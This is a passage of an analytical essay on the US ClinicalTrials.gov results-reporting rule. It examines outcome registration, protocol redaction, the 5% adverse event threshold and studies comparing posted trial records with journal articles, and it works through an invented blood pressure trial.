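When a responsible party first creates the results part of a record, the system copies in the registered outcomes. HHS gave consistency and less typing as its reasons. Copying also makes omissions a little harder, because a sponsor that wants to leave out an outcome has to alter or remove the existing entry.

The copy is only as reliable as the registration at that moment, and sponsors can edit the registration throughout the trial. HHS also lets them edit the copied text to clarify it. They must generally update the registration at least once a year if something has changed, and again when they first file results. If researchers amend the protocol in a way they must tell participants about, sponsors must update the registration within 30 days after an ethics board approves the amendment.

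Suppose the sponsor in the invented trial wants to switch its primary outcome from the three-month result to the six-week result. It changes the registration and creates the results form a week later. The form lists the six-week result as primary, and the finished table doesn't show that the primary outcome changed. Audits of trial records have found that sponsors make such changes.

The site's public archive keeps the earlier version, so a reader can find the switch by comparing the versions. Few doctors looking up a drug are likely to do that. A flag in the table on any outcome that the sponsor changed after the primary completion date would let readers see the change without checking the archive.

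The rule makes it risky to change the registration alone, because HHS's definition ties the primary outcome to the protocol. If the protocol still names the three-month result, labelling the six-week result as primary would be a false entry. The sponsor would have to amend the protocol too, and may have an honest reason to do so, such as a better way to measure the outcome becoming available during a long trial. But the rule does not define "prespecified", so it does not settle how late in a trial a new outcome can still qualify.

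### The protocol and analysis plan as a check

HHS requires the full protocol because it concluded that the structured fields could not capture everything a reader might need, such as how researchers selected participants or which statistical techniques they used. It also requires the analysis plan because it believed that many of the benefits commenters expected from the protocol came from its statistical section, which some sponsors write as a separate document. Posting the documents also keeps them available after a sponsor's duty to retain them ends.

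These documents narrow several of the gaps in the outcome tables. In the invented trial, the analysis plan should show whether the sponsor meant to analyse 160 people or 200, and how it meant to handle the dropouts. If the plan called for all 200 and the table covers 160, a reader can see the mismatch. The cover page of each document must also carry a date. HHS wanted the date for identification, but readers can also compare it with the primary completion date. An analysis plan dated two months after the last reading would deserve some suspicion, although there could be nothing wrong with it if nobody had yet looked at which participants were in which arm.

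The filed documents may not show how the plan changed. The rule requires a copy that includes all amendments that an ethics board has approved and that apply to every site. HHS expected that by the end of the trial these changes "would already be incorporated into the document," so a reader may see only the final wording and not the original outcome it replaced. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, had recommended sharing all versions.

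The rule also sets no standard for what a protocol or analysis plan must contain. A plan to "handle missing data appropriately" would be acceptable, and the sponsor could then choose either result in the completers example. This is perhaps the weakest point in the arrangement, because the duty to report prespecified analyses depends on how much the sponsor specified.

### Outcomes outside the plan

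Sponsors can leave out exploratory outcomes, and they have some say in which outcomes count as exploratory. Under HHS's definition, a secondary outcome must be part of a prespecified analysis plan, and the sponsor must not have classed it as "an exploratory or other measure." A sponsor that plans to analyse kidney function can therefore avoid having to report it by calling the measure exploratory.

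A sponsor has to label a measure exploratory before it knows the results, so it can't use the label to hide a particular disappointing result. But it can label ten measures exploratory, wait for the data, and publish only the two that look favourable. Commenters worried that the rule would require them to post exploratory analyses, and HHS assured them that it would not. There is a reasonable case for this, since researchers might measure less if they had to report everything they looked at. If the protocol lists all ten measures, readers can at least see that eight were not reported.

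### What redaction can hide

That check depends on being able to read the protocol. The responsible party may black out trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal information, but not the names, metrics and time points of the primary and secondary outcomes, because it must report those elsewhere in the record.

Exploratory outcomes do not have this protection, because sponsors don't have to report them anywhere else. Neither does the method for handling dropouts, which has no required field of its own. A sponsor would struggle to justify calling either a trade secret, but it may never have to, because HHS does not intend to check the documents for trade secrets. The department might, however, contact a sponsor that appears to have removed required information.

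One commenter warned that redaction could remove details that readers need to understand the results. HHS replied that sponsors would still have to complete all the other required fields. That only partly answers the concern in the completers example, because the other fields would show that the average covers 160 of the 200 people but not whether the sponsor had planned to average only those 160.

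The department also noted that, in its experience, protocols do not contain proprietary information. If that is right, honest sponsors should rarely need to redact anything beyond names and addresses, and readers would have reason to ask why a passage in the statistical section was redacted.

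## Adverse event tables and the 5% threshold

Sponsors register the benefits they plan to measure, but nobody can register every harm in advance. The adverse event tables therefore cover whatever harm the researchers recorded, expected or not. Section 11.48(a)(4) of the 2016 rule requires three of them, each with a column for every arm or comparison group:

- deaths from any cause
- all serious adverse events
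- other adverse events that exceed a frequency of 5% in at least one arm

A sponsor has to report every death and every serious adverse event it recorded, however rare. The 5% threshold applies only to the table of other adverse events.

### Deaths, serious events and the rest

An adverse event is serious if it causes death, threatens life, puts someone in hospital or prolongs a hospital stay, causes lasting incapacity, or results in a birth defect. Other important medical events can count as serious if the person might need treatment to prevent one of those outcomes. HHS's example is convulsions that don't lead to a hospital stay.

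Classifying these borderline events takes medical judgement, and the classification can determine whether they are reported. Suppose four of the 200 people on the blood pressure drug faint and a doctor treats them at the clinic. If the investigators class the fainting as serious, all four cases appear in the record. Otherwise the sponsor may leave them out, because 2% is below the 5% threshold.

Sponsors don't have to make such a judgement about deaths. HHS added the mortality table in 2016 because the other tables can hide deaths. For example, a sponsor might list six heart attacks as serious events without showing how many were fatal. Only one of the commenters who addressed the mortality table opposed it, arguing that it would make participants easier to identify. HHS replied that the tables contain only totals and that it expected to grant very few waivers. The sponsor must report any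 death it recorded, even if the protocol had no plan for reporting deaths, according to the National Library of Medicine's training slides *Adverse Event Information* (2024).

### Events count whatever their cause

The legal definition of an adverse event does not depend on the event's cause, so the classification includes even car accidents and homicides, under "social circumstances".

Suppose three people on the blood pressure drug fall at home and are hospitalized, and the investigators blame loose rugs. The sponsor still has to list the falls as serious events. A reader who sees three falls on the drug and none on placebo can ask whether low blood pressure made people unsteady.

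The rule thus doesn't rely on the sponsor to judge what caused each event. A sponsor could easily bias that judgement, since a single fall or headache can have many explanations. The National Institutes of Health's *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Submission* (2014), the proposal that preceded the rule, accepts that judging causes is useful while a trial is running, because researchers may need to change the trial to protect participants. Once the trial is over, comparing the arms gives better evidence. Random assignment should spread accidents and unrelated illnesses about evenly, so a clear excess in one arm suggests the treatment caused it.

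Some commenters wanted sponsors to report which events they attributed to the treatment, to prevent misunderstandings about its safety, and one wanted to limit the tables to events considered related to it. Others replied that researchers have no agreed method for making these attributions, and one pointed out that the FDA tells its own reviewers to discount them. HHS left attribution out and planned to add a standard note to each record explaining that the tables generally list events regardless of cause. One commenter thought such a note would mislead readers about deaths, because randomised trials are done to find out whether a treatment affects deaths.

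HHS's reasoning is weaker for single-arm trials, which the rule also covers. If 30 of 200 people on a drug have headaches and there is no second arm, readers can't tell how many would have had headaches anyway. An investigator's opinion about the cause might help a little, though the investigator would still be working for the sponsor.

### People affected and people at risk

For each serious or other adverse event, the responsible party enters a name, an organ system, the number of people affected and the number at risk, meaning the number assessed for that event. The party picks the organ system from a menu of 27 categories, such as cardiac disorders and eye disorders. The filing system divides the number affected by the number at risk to get the frequency.

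Congress had asked for the "number and frequency" of events without specifying whether to count people or occurrences. The National Institutes of Health gave the example of 20 headaches in an arm of 100 people, which could mean that 20 people had one headache each or that one person had 20. The agency chose to count people so that readers could compare the number who may have benefited from a treatment with the number who had adverse events.

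Sponsors don't have to report how many times each adverse event occurred, although nearly half of the results they filed in 2012 for trials probably covered by the law included this number. Without it, a person who felt dizzy once counts the same as one who felt dizzy every morning for three months.

The number at risk usually equals the number who started the trial, and the system fills in that number by default for every event. But the number at risk can be smaller. Suppose the researchers tested potassium levels in only 100 of the 200 people on the drug and found 6 abnormal results. The frequency is 6%, so the sponsor must list the event. If the sponsor forgot to change the default of 200 to 100, it would get 3% and might wrongly leave the event out.

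### When and how researchers ask

The 2016 rule required two fields that had been optional, the time frame and the collection approach. In 2015, nearly 60% of the results filed for trials probably covered by the law gave the time frame, and 74% gave the collection approach.

The time frame is the period over which researchers recorded events for each participant. CU Anschutz's *Understanding the "Time Frame" field in the Adverse Events Module* (2021) gives the example of a trial that follows each person for eight weeks but takes two years to enrol and follow everyone, where the correct entry is eight weeks. Readers need the time frame because more people will have a headache in a year than in eight weeks, so frequencies recorded over different periods are not directly comparable.

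The collection approach is either systematic or non-systematic. In a systematic assessment, researchers look for particular events by a set method, such as a symptom checklist or regular blood tests. In a non-systematic one, they rely on participants to mention problems unprompted. Trials that use non-systematic assessment typically record fewer events.

Less careful questioning can therefore remove an event from the table. In the invented trial, 15 of the 200 people on the drug might tick "headache" on a checklist (7.5%), while only 9 would mention a headache unprompted (4.5%). The sponsor would have to list headaches only if it used the checklist. Readers can tell from the label "non-systematic" that events may be missing, but not which ones.

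The boundary between the "systematic" and "non-systematic" labels is also unclear. One commenter asked about trials in which an investigator regularly asks participants whether they have had any adverse events. HHS classed such a general question as non-systematic, but the form's definitions give "regular investigator assessment" as an example of a systematic method, so two sponsors could label the same practice differently.

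A protocol may limit collection to serious adverse events or, in a device trial, to events in the parts of the body that the device might affect. The sponsor then has to describe the limitation in a text field. A reader who skips that field could mistake an empty table for evidence that no adverse events occurred.

### Where the 5% came from

The 5% threshold comes from the *Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007*. The act's fallback requirements, which took effect in September 2009 after HHS missed its deadline, included a table of other adverse events that "exceed a frequency of 5 percent within any arm".

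For a year before that, sponsors could file adverse events voluntarily and set any threshold, which let NIH test whether a figure other than 5% would work better. The 2014 proposal kept the statute's 5% threshold.

The 5% threshold was open to doubt from early on. *Adverse Event Reporting*, a set of slides by Zarin from when the fallback was still pending, notes that the CONSORT guidelines for reporting trials call it poor practice to report only events above a certain frequency. The slides also cite FDA guidance on drug labels, which a single percentage for every trial does not meet, because the guidance says the cut-off should suit the amount of safety data, the design of the trials and the condition being treated.

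Some commenters on the 2014 proposal wanted a threshold of 0%, which would make sponsors list every event. They said that 5% had no clear scientific basis and could let some findings go unreported. HHS answered that the figure came from the statute, and did not offer a scientific reason for it. It said its approach balanced the burden of reporting every event in every trial against the scientific value of letting sponsors report rarer events.

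Another commenter worried that when a drug is tested in several arms, for instance at different doses, an event might affect more than 5% of everyone who took the drug without exceeding 5% in any one arm. This cannot happen if each person belongs to only one arm, because the overall percentage is an average of the percentages in the arms, weighted by arm size.

Combining arms can hide an adverse event. Suppose 14 of 200 people on a high dose feel sick (7%), against 4 of 200 on a low dose (2%). If the sponsor combines the doses, the frequency is 18 out of 400, or 4.5%, which is below the 5% threshold. The regulation still requires the sponsor to list the event, because it applies the threshold to each arm. But if the sponsor overlooks this, readers can't detect the mistake from the combined column.

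### More disclosure but not less

The law sets a maximum threshold, and the sponsor can choose a lower one. The official *Adverse Event Data Preparation Checklist* asks for a number from 0 to 5. At 0, the table lists every event that any participant had.

A sponsor that picks a threshold below 5% must state it and apply it to every event in every arm. Otherwise it could choose which side effects to show, for example by using 2% for nausea and 5% for dizziness. HHS also refused to allow thresholds above 5%, because a sponsor could raise the threshold to leave out a common side effect.

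The rule does not require sponsors to choose the threshold before they see the data. They report it along with the results, when they already know which events each threshold would include. The threshold is public, though, and researchers can compare it across trials using AACT, a downloadable database of ClinicalTrials.gov records that has a field for it. Many sponsors disclose no more than they must. *Reporting of the safety from allergic rhinitis trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*, a study of hay fever treatments, found a median threshold of 5% in the records it examined.

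In the invented trial, suppose the number at risk is 200 in each arm and the researchers record these events, none of them serious:

| Event | Drug | Placebo | Compulsory at 5%? | Highest whole-number threshold that includes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headache | 11 (5.5%) | 8 (4.0%) | Yes | 5% |
| Cough | 10 (5.0%) | 4 (2.0%) | No | 4% |
| Dizziness | 9 (4.5%) | 3 (1.5%) | No | 4% |
| Vertigo | 7 (3.5%) | 1 (0.5%) | No | 3% |
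| Light-headedness | 6 (3.0%) | 1 (0.5%) | No | 2% |

The sponsor must list headache and give the figures for both arms, even though the placebo arm is below the threshold. It may leave out cough, because 10 out of 200 is exactly 5% and the regulation covers only events that exceed 5%. HHS's summary of the rule describes the table as covering events at "5 percent or more", which would include cough, but sponsors must follow the regulation's wording.

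The headache row shows a fairly small difference between the arms, 11 people against 8, while the omitted cough row would have shown a larger one, 10 against 4. An event's frequency is a poor guide to whether the drug caused it, because complaints such as headache are common on placebo too.

Each table also gives the total number of people affected. For other adverse events, this total includes only people who had an event above the threshold, so it doesn't reveal the missing cases. If nobody in the drug arm had more than one of these events, 43 people were affected, but at a threshold of 5% the total is 11.

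### Three names for one complaint

Dizziness, vertigo and light-headedness can be different words for much the same experience. If no one on the drug reported more than one of them, 22 people (11% of the arm) had one of these complaints, against 5 (2.5%) on placebo. Recorded under one name, they would be the most common side effect in the table, but the sponsor may leave out all three when they are recorded separately, because each falls below 5%.

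This need not be deliberate. A trial may have dozens of clinics where investigators write down what participants tell them, and the rule leaves the sponsor to decide which descriptions belong together. Zarin listed "splitting vs. lumping" among the unresolved issues in the early slides. Lumping can mislead too. If a sponsor files three cases of fainting under "dizziness", readers will see the cases but won't know that anyone lost consciousness.

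The National Institutes of Health considered requiring a single vocabulary, which would make splitting harder. Drug companies mostly use versions of MedDRA, an international dictionary of medical terms, but device makers and universities use other vocabularies or none. Converting data from one vocabulary to another after a trial could lose or distort information. The agency also considered requiring one only for trials starting after a future date, such as 2017, but concluded that no existing vocabulary suited every kind of trial.

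A different safeguard, proposed in 2014, was to require the total number of people affected within each organ system. The National Institutes of Health illustrated the need with two trials, one listing 5 people with "rash" and the other listing 2 people for each of three kinds of rash. Readers can't tell which trial had more people with skin problems, because some people in the second trial may have had more than one kind of rash.

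Many commenters opposed these totals. They said that researchers do not routinely summarise events this way, that the work would burden academic medical centres in particular, and that HHS had no authority to go beyond the statute. HHS maintained that it had the authority but dropped the requirement because of the burden.

The totals might not have shown the dizziness anyway. Where a sponsor listed no events in an organ system, the website would have treated the share of people who had one as below 5%. If headache had also been below the threshold, and the sponsor had filed all three names for dizziness under nervous system disorders, the site would have put the share for that system below 5% when it was at least 11%. The sponsor could also have divided the cases between organ systems, for example by filing vertigo under ear disorders.

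A threshold of 0% would be a simpler remedy. All three names would appear in the table, and readers could add up the counts. They still would not know whether some people appeared in more than one row, but they would know that between 9 and 22 people on the drug had felt dizzy in some way.

### Arms of ten and arms of a thousand

Because the threshold is a percentage, the number of cases a sponsor may leave out grows with the size of the arm:

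| People at risk in each arm | Most cases per arm that can go unlisted |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 |
| 200 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 500 |

In an arm of 10, one person with a cough is 10%, so the sponsor must list the cough. Readers learn very little from that row. If the drug has no effect on coughs and the other arm also has 10 people, the case was equally likely to turn up in either arm.

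In an arm of 1,000 people, the sponsor may leave out a cough that affected 50 of them. If only 20 of 1,000 people on placebo had a cough, chance would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand trials. The rule would let the sponsor omit this strong evidence of a side effect, even though it requires the sponsor to report the isolated case in the small trial.

Larger trials are best able to detect uncommon harms, so the threshold allows the most omissions where the data are most informative. A lower threshold for larger arms would fit the FDA's labelling guidance better, though it would complicate the rule. Serious events have no threshold, but non-serious ones, such as a persistent cough or dizziness, may still lead a patient to stop taking a drug.

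### Checking one table against another

The participant flow table has no frequency threshold, so it can reveal harms that the adverse event tables omit. In the invented trial, 22 people left the drug arm because of an adverse event. Suppose the adverse event tables list only 11 people on the drug with headaches and 4 with serious events. Even if all 15 left the trial, at least 7 others must have left because of an event that neither table lists.

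Readers would not learn that the 7 had felt dizzy, but they would know to look for an explanation in the journal article or ask the sponsor. The check works only if the sponsor has reported why participants left, which is optional.

Readers can also compare the number at risk with the number who started. If 200 people started in the drug group and the number at risk is 160, the sponsor may have counted events only among those who finished, leaving out people who stopped because the drug made them ill. The gap can also have an innocent reason, such as people who never took a dose. Sponsors must explain such gaps in the baseline and outcome tables. The regulation doesn't require this for adverse events, but the form already has a text field for an explanation, so requiring one would add only about a sentence to what sponsors write.

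A record can list a death as a reason for leaving the trial, as an outcome, or as the result of a serious adverse event. The National Library of Medicine instructs sponsors to include all of these deaths in the mortality table, so the table's total should be at least the number of people whose deaths appear elsewhere in the record.

Readers who check only the mortality table may miss deaths reported in other parts of a trial's record. *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine* examined 45 trials with adverse event data and found deaths reported in the posted records of 20. Eight of the 20 records gave them in the mortality field, eight in the outcome or participant flow tables, and four elsewhere in the adverse event section. These figures do not show that any sponsor broke the law, because the mortality table is compulsory only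 for trials with a primary completion date on or after 18 January 2017.

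## Posted records compared with journal articles

A sponsor that posts a trial's results often also publishes an article about the trial. Both accounts draw on the same data, but the posted record has to follow the official form, while authors and editors largely decide what goes into the article. Researchers have compared the two to test what the form achieves. If the record lists serious adverse events and the article doesn't, a lack of data can't explain the omission.

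### How the comparison works

Researchers start from a set of trials with posted results and look for the matching articles by following links in the trial records or searching journal databases for the trials' registration numbers. They check that each article describes the same trial as the record, then extract the same items from both sources.

Researchers can check whether an item appears in both the record and the article, or whether the two figures match. Suppose the record of the invented blood pressure trial lists four people on the drug with serious adverse events. If the article gives three, it contradicts the record. If it never mentions serious events, it is incomplete, and researchers have to decide whether to count that as a discrepancy too. The decision is harder if the record gives zero, because the authors may not have thought the absence of events worth mentioning. Studies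 handle these cases differently, so their discrepancy rates are hard to compare.

### What the form asks for, records contain

Riveros, Dechartres and colleagues (2013), in *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov*, made the first large comparison. In March 2012 they found 1,592 completed phase 3 and 4 randomised drug trials with posted results and drew a random sample of 600. Half of the 594 eligible trials had no journal article. After excluding single-arm trials, trials with four or more arms and some others, they had 202 pairs of posted records and articles. They defined completeness for each part of the results. For example, a complete account of participant flow had to give the numbers assigned, lost to follow-up and analysed in each arm.

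| Part of the results | Complete in posted records | Complete in articles |
|---|---|---|
| Participant flow | 64% | 48% |
| Primary outcome | 79% | 69% |
| Adverse events | 73% | 45% |
| Serious adverse events in each arm | 99% | 63% |

Reporting of single items varied much more, and the pattern follows the design of the form. Sponsors seem to supply what the form requires and little else. The number of people assigned to each arm has a compulsory row, and it appeared in 99% of records and 95% of articles. The number who received their assigned treatment is an optional milestone, which appeared in 14% of records and 40% of articles. The form has no row for the number assessed for eligibility, which appeared in 1% of records and 65% of articles.

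For outcomes measured as averages, 96% of records gave a measure of spread or precision, compared with 64% of articles. Without this measure, other researchers usually can't combine the result with those of similar trials. For yes-or-no outcomes, more articles than records gave the number of participants with the event (66% compared with 55%), because sponsors often posted a percentage instead.

Twenty-nine articles listed only the adverse events whose frequency differed significantly between the trial arms, which is direct evidence of selective reporting. No posted record was limited in this way.

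Most figures for the primary outcome matched where Riveros and colleagues could compare them. Both sources gave the number of events for 31 trials with a yes-or-no outcome, and the numbers were the same in 27. But they couldn't compare the figures for 96 of the 202 trials, usually because one source lacked a figure or used a different measure.

### Serious events that articles leave out

The 63% figure for serious adverse events could have an innocent explanation. If nobody in a trial had a serious event, the authors might not mention the subject. Much the same team tested this two years later. Tang, Ravaud and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of serious adverse events posted at ClinicalTrials.gov*, sampled 300 trials that all had at least one serious adverse event in the posted record. They found no article for 78 and excluded 20 because the article covered a different period or number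 of arms. That again left 202 pairs:

| Serious adverse events in the article | Trials |
|---|---|
| No mention | 26 |
| A statement that none occurred | 4 |
| Incomplete numbers | 33 |
| Numbers for each arm that differ from the record | 44 |
| Numbers for each arm that match the record | 95 |

Only 69% of these articles gave numbers for each arm, barely more than the 63% in the earlier study. Nearly all of them would have done so if authors skipped the subject only when they had nothing to report, so that explanation accounts for little of the gap.

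Of the 30 articles that did not mention serious events or stated that none occurred, 12 covered trials with more than 10 such events in the record, including 6 trials with more than 100. The numbers for each arm differed between the article and the record in 44 trials. The record had more events in 31 of these, and in 21 of the 31 the gap was at least 30% in one or more arms. Ten articles with incomplete numbers covered only events that the authors attributed to the drug or considered of interest, a restriction that is not allowed in the posted record.

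Hartung, Zarin and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting discrepancies between the ClinicalTrials.gov results database and peer-reviewed publications*, had found a similar pattern in a random sample of phase 3 and 4 trials. Records listed serious adverse events for 84 trials. Of the corresponding articles, 11 did not mention these events, 5 reported none and 21 gave a different number, so 44% did not match the record. For the 29 trials with deaths in the record, 28% of the articles differed from it. The sample was small and included some of the first results posted, when sponsors were still learning to use the form. Hartung and colleagues concluded that nobody could tell which source was more accurate.

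According to *Study Finds Widespread Problems in Reporting of Clinical Trial Results* (Gaffney, 2014), Becker and colleagues compared 96 trials in leading journals with their posted records and found at least one discrepancy in 93. This is the most alarming figure from that period but also the least informative, because a trial has dozens of items to compare and a single mismatch is likely even when both accounts were prepared carefully. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) found at least one discrepancy in 74% of phase 3 trials published in leading journals between January 2016 and June 2017. That may be an improvement, but the two samples differ.

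Becker and colleagues found that only 16% of secondary outcomes measuring benefit appeared in both the registry and the journal article with matching results, according to Medical Xpress' *Discrepancies between trial results reported on clinical trial registry and in journals* (2014). The researchers thought their sample was probably a best case, because it came from leading journals, which review manuscripts more rigorously than most.

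*Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies*, a 2016 systematic review by Golder and colleagues, found 11 studies that counted adverse events in published and unpublished accounts of the same trials. All 11 found more in the unpublished accounts. The comparison by Tang and colleagues is among them, so the review is not entirely independent evidence. One of the 11 also found more adverse events in clinical study reports, the long documents that companies write for regulators, than in registry reports, so a posted record can be fuller than an article and still leave events out.

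### Agreement with an outside source

A posted record and a journal article can agree and both be wrong, because the same sponsor usually supplies the numbers for both. If the investigators misclassified an event or never recorded it, it will be wrong or missing in both places. When the numbers differ, the comparison doesn't show which source is right.

*ClinicalTrials.gov and Drugs@FDA* (Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues, 2016) compared the posted records of 100 randomised trials with a third source, the FDA's published medical and statistical reviews of the same drugs, which were approved between January 2013 and July 2014. The definitions and results of the primary outcomes largely agreed. This is the best evidence that posted figures are usually accurate, at least for drugs that reached the market and for primary outcomes, which attract the most scrutiny. The National Library of Medicine,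 which runs ClinicalTrials.gov, funded the study, and two of its officials co-wrote it.

Schwartz and colleagues could not validate half of the secondary outcomes, or the serious adverse events and deaths, against FDA reviews, because reviewers publish only the outcomes that matter for their decision and often combine adverse events from several trials. The reviews therefore could not be used to confirm the tables in which posted records most clearly surpass articles.

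A poor trial can also produce accurate figures. In the interview *ClinicalTrials.gov and Drugs@fda.gov Report Complementary Information*, the researchers pointed out that FDA reviewers may question a trial's comparison drug, its dose or an unvalidated outcome measure. These concerns would not appear in a correct table.

### What the missing events were

Recent comparisons in narrower fields show more clearly what an article's readers miss. *Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy* (Colcott, Guerin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed trials that combined therapy with MDMA (ecstasy), mostly for post-traumatic stress disorder. In the eight studies where serious adverse events could be compared, the posted records listed 13 and the articles 9. The four events missing from the articles were all in the MDMA groups: cancer that had spread to the central nervous system, a broken collarbone, a fainting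 episode and suicidal behaviour.

MDMA is unlikely to have caused the cancer, which may be why the article left it out. But a psychiatrist would want to know about suicidal behaviour, even if the underlying illness could also explain it. With so few events, omitting one can change a reader's view of the treatment.

For non-serious events, Colcott and colleagues could compare only five studies, which had 1,487 events in the records and 661 in the articles. Part of this gap may come from stated limits on what the articles covered. For example, in the articles on the two phase 3 trials, the authors listed only the more common events they considered related to MDMA.

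*An analysis of controlled human infection studies registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Toomey, Adams-Phipps and colleagues, 2025) examined studies in which researchers deliberately expose volunteers to an infection such as malaria or influenza. It counted a discrepancy only when the posted record and the journal article both gave clear numbers and those numbers differed, so omissions did not count. The number of people with serious adverse events differed in 3 of 34 studies, and the number with any adverse event differed in 13 of 21.

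The low figure for serious events depends on the exclusion. Toomey and colleagues separately found five people whose serious events appeared in a record but in none of the matching articles. One had a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) and another had a ruptured Achilles tendon. The records included no discussion of whether the infections were related to these events.

In this field, the comparison of completed studies covered only 46 of 264, because it needed studies with both a linked article and posted results. Of the 264, 156 linked to at least one article, but only 66 had posted results. The law does not cover every such study, but a reader who relied on posted records would find no results for three quarters of them. Sponsors who post results may also be more careful than those who don't, so the records in a paired comparison could be better than average.

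### Articles that report more

Articles sometimes report non-serious harms more fully than the posted record does. Strikić and Pranić (2026), in *Evaluation of consistency in adverse event reporting between trial registry and publications*, compared 68 pairs of records and articles from trials of COVID-19 treatments. The number of people with other (non-serious) adverse events differed in 55 pairs. The article had the higher number in 30 of these and the record in 14, while 11 articles gave no number. *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine* found a similar pattern on a smaller scale. The two sources gave different numbers for these events in 13 trials, and the article had the higher number in 9 of them. A likely reason is that articles can list events below the 5% threshold that most sponsors use in the record.

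The transfusion trials are also an exception on deaths, since 27 of the 45 articles reported them but only 20 of the records did. Their results date from 2009 to 2019, and for most of that period the form had no separate place for deaths.

Vuković and Pranić (2025), in *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials*, compared 258 pairs of posted records and journal articles. In 58 pairs, at least one category of other adverse event appeared only in the article, and in 50, at least one event appeared only in the record. In 179 pairs, the record lacked a p-value or the name of the statistical method. Anyone who wants a full account of a trial therefore needs both sources.

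The number of discrepancies in the same study depends heavily on how zeros are treated. Vuković and Pranić report discrepancies in serious adverse events for 62% of the trials, or about 161. In 84 of these, the record gave zero and the article did not mention serious adverse events. About half of the apparent discrepancies are therefore missing zeros, which are a fault in the articles but a much smaller one than omitting events that occurred.

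### Knee replacement trials before and after the 2016 rule

Most of these comparisons cannot show whether the 2016 rule changed anything, because they treat all the trials as one group. Camasso, Herring and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Completeness of Safety Reporting in Clinical Trials*, separated trials that started before the rule took effect from those that started on or after that date. In June 2025 they searched ClinicalTrials.gov for knee replacement trials with posted results that had started between September 2009 and the end of 2024. They excluded 158 for lack of an article and ended up with 92 pairs of posted records and articles, 60 from the earlier group and 32 from the later one.

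The clearest change concerned deaths:

| No death count given | Started before the rule (60 trials) | Started after the rule (32 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Posted record | 23 (38%) | 1 (3%) |
| Journal article | 52 (87%) | 25 (78%) |

The sample is small, but if the two groups had the same underlying rate of missing counts, chance would produce a split as uneven as the one in the records less than once in 1,000 times. The change in the articles, from 87% to 78%, could easily be due to chance.

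The articles also serve as a rough control group, because they describe the same trials as the records and were often written by the same people. If researchers had become more conscientious about reporting deaths over the years, the articles should have improved too, but more than three quarters of the later ones still lacked a death count.

Camasso and colleagues nonetheless concluded that the rule had not significantly improved reporting. They gave each trial a score from 0 to 7, with one point for each of these items:

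- deaths from any cause
- the number of people with serious adverse events
- the total number of serious adverse events
- the number of people with other adverse events
- the total number of other adverse events
- the number at risk for other adverse events
- the frequency threshold

They then fitted one trend line to the scores of trials that started before the rule and another to those that started after it, and found no significant jump between the two. Larger trials scored higher, by about 0.3 points for every 100 extra participants.

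This score is a poor test of the rule. The rule created a new table for only one of the seven items, deaths. The two event totals are optional, and the other items belong to tables that had been compulsory since 2009. The share of records with a death count rose from 62% to 97%, which adds an average of 0.35 points to the seven-point score. If scores typically vary by 1.5 points from trial to trial, a comparison of 60 trials with 32 has a margin of error of about 0.65 points and would usually miss a rise of that size.

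The researchers used the Durbin–Watson test to check whether successive trials had similar errors around the trend line, which would make the results unreliable. A value near 2 indicates no such problem, and a value near 0 indicates a severe one. They report 2.036 for the earlier trials and 0.000 for the later ones and treat both as reassuring, but the second value is either a mistake or a sign that the model does not suit the data.

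### How blanks and zeros were coded

In the knee replacement study, Camasso and colleagues also report that the number of people with serious adverse events did not match in 80 of 92 trials. That total looks worse than it is, because in 37 of the 80 the record gave zero and the article gave no number. The more troubling mismatches are the 36 trials in which the record had more people with serious events than the article. The article had more in only 3.

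The study reports that the total number of serious events was mismatched in 87 trials, or 95%. In 35 of those trials, neither source gave a total, so they hardly count as disagreements. The study also states that the article had more events than the posted record in 24 trials, but the categories then add up to 107 instead of 87, a discrepancy that would disappear if the number were 4.

Of the 92 records, 90 had an adverse event table, and nearly all gave the number of people affected. Only 47% of records "reported" serious adverse events, both before and after the rule, but that figure appears to refer to the total number of events, which is optional. It therefore probably doesn't show that sponsors ignore the law.

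Of the 31 later records with a death count, 28 listed zero. So at least 21 of the 25 later articles without a count describe trials whose records list no deaths. The new table mostly replaced blanks, which readers could interpret either way, with explicit zeros, and did not uncover a series of hidden deaths after knee surgery.

### Whether a dedicated field makes the difference

The knee replacement trials suggest that the older, general duty to list serious adverse events left many records without a death count, and that a compulsory table for deaths fixed the problem almost completely. By contrast, sponsors filled in the optional event totals, which are in the same part of the form, no more often after the rule than before it.

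Camasso and colleagues probably understate the effect because they sorted trials by start date, while the duty to fill in the death table depends on the primary completion date. A trial that began in 2015 and collected its last primary data in 2018 therefore counts as "before" even if the rule applied to it. Of the 60 records in the "before" group, 31 listed zero deaths. The form previously had no field for deaths, so many of those zeros may come from trials that finished under the new rule.

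Other fields of medicine show the same change. In the anaesthesiology trials, deaths were the only item whose reporting improved over time. Vuković and Pranić found 76 records with no death count, none of them from a trial that had to comply with the rule. In the COVID-19 trials, which all started after the rule took effect, all 68 records included a death count, compared with 54 of the 68 articles. All ten of the later hay fever trials in *Reporting of the safety from allergic rhinitis trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* also had a completed death table.

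The COVID-19 trials are especially informative because many of the patients were dangerously ill. The records listed at least one death in 47 trials, and the articles did so in 42. At least five articles therefore either omitted deaths or reported none for a trial whose compulsory table listed some.

The comparisons cannot show whether the improvement came from the field itself, from the legal duty HHS imposed when it introduced the table, or from NIH staff checking submissions for gaps. There is slight evidence that the form matters apart from the law. By the researchers' own classification, 5 of the 32 later knee replacement trials were not FDA-regulated, yet only one of the 32 records lacked a death count. The sponsors of at least four trials therefore supplied the number without a legal duty, though five trials are too few to settle the point.

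The rule may also have improved other parts of reporting. Vuković and Pranić cite a 2025 analysis by Mughal and colleagues that found better reporting of almost every type of item in 2017–2021 than in 2010–2014, and suggest that anaesthesiology may differ from other fields. The knee replacement score also left out several items that the rule made compulsory, such as the time frame for adverse events.

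The case for a dedicated field is therefore strong for a narrow kind of information, a single number that the sponsor already has and can enter in seconds. A death is also unusually easy to define, unlike a participant's reason for leaving a trial.

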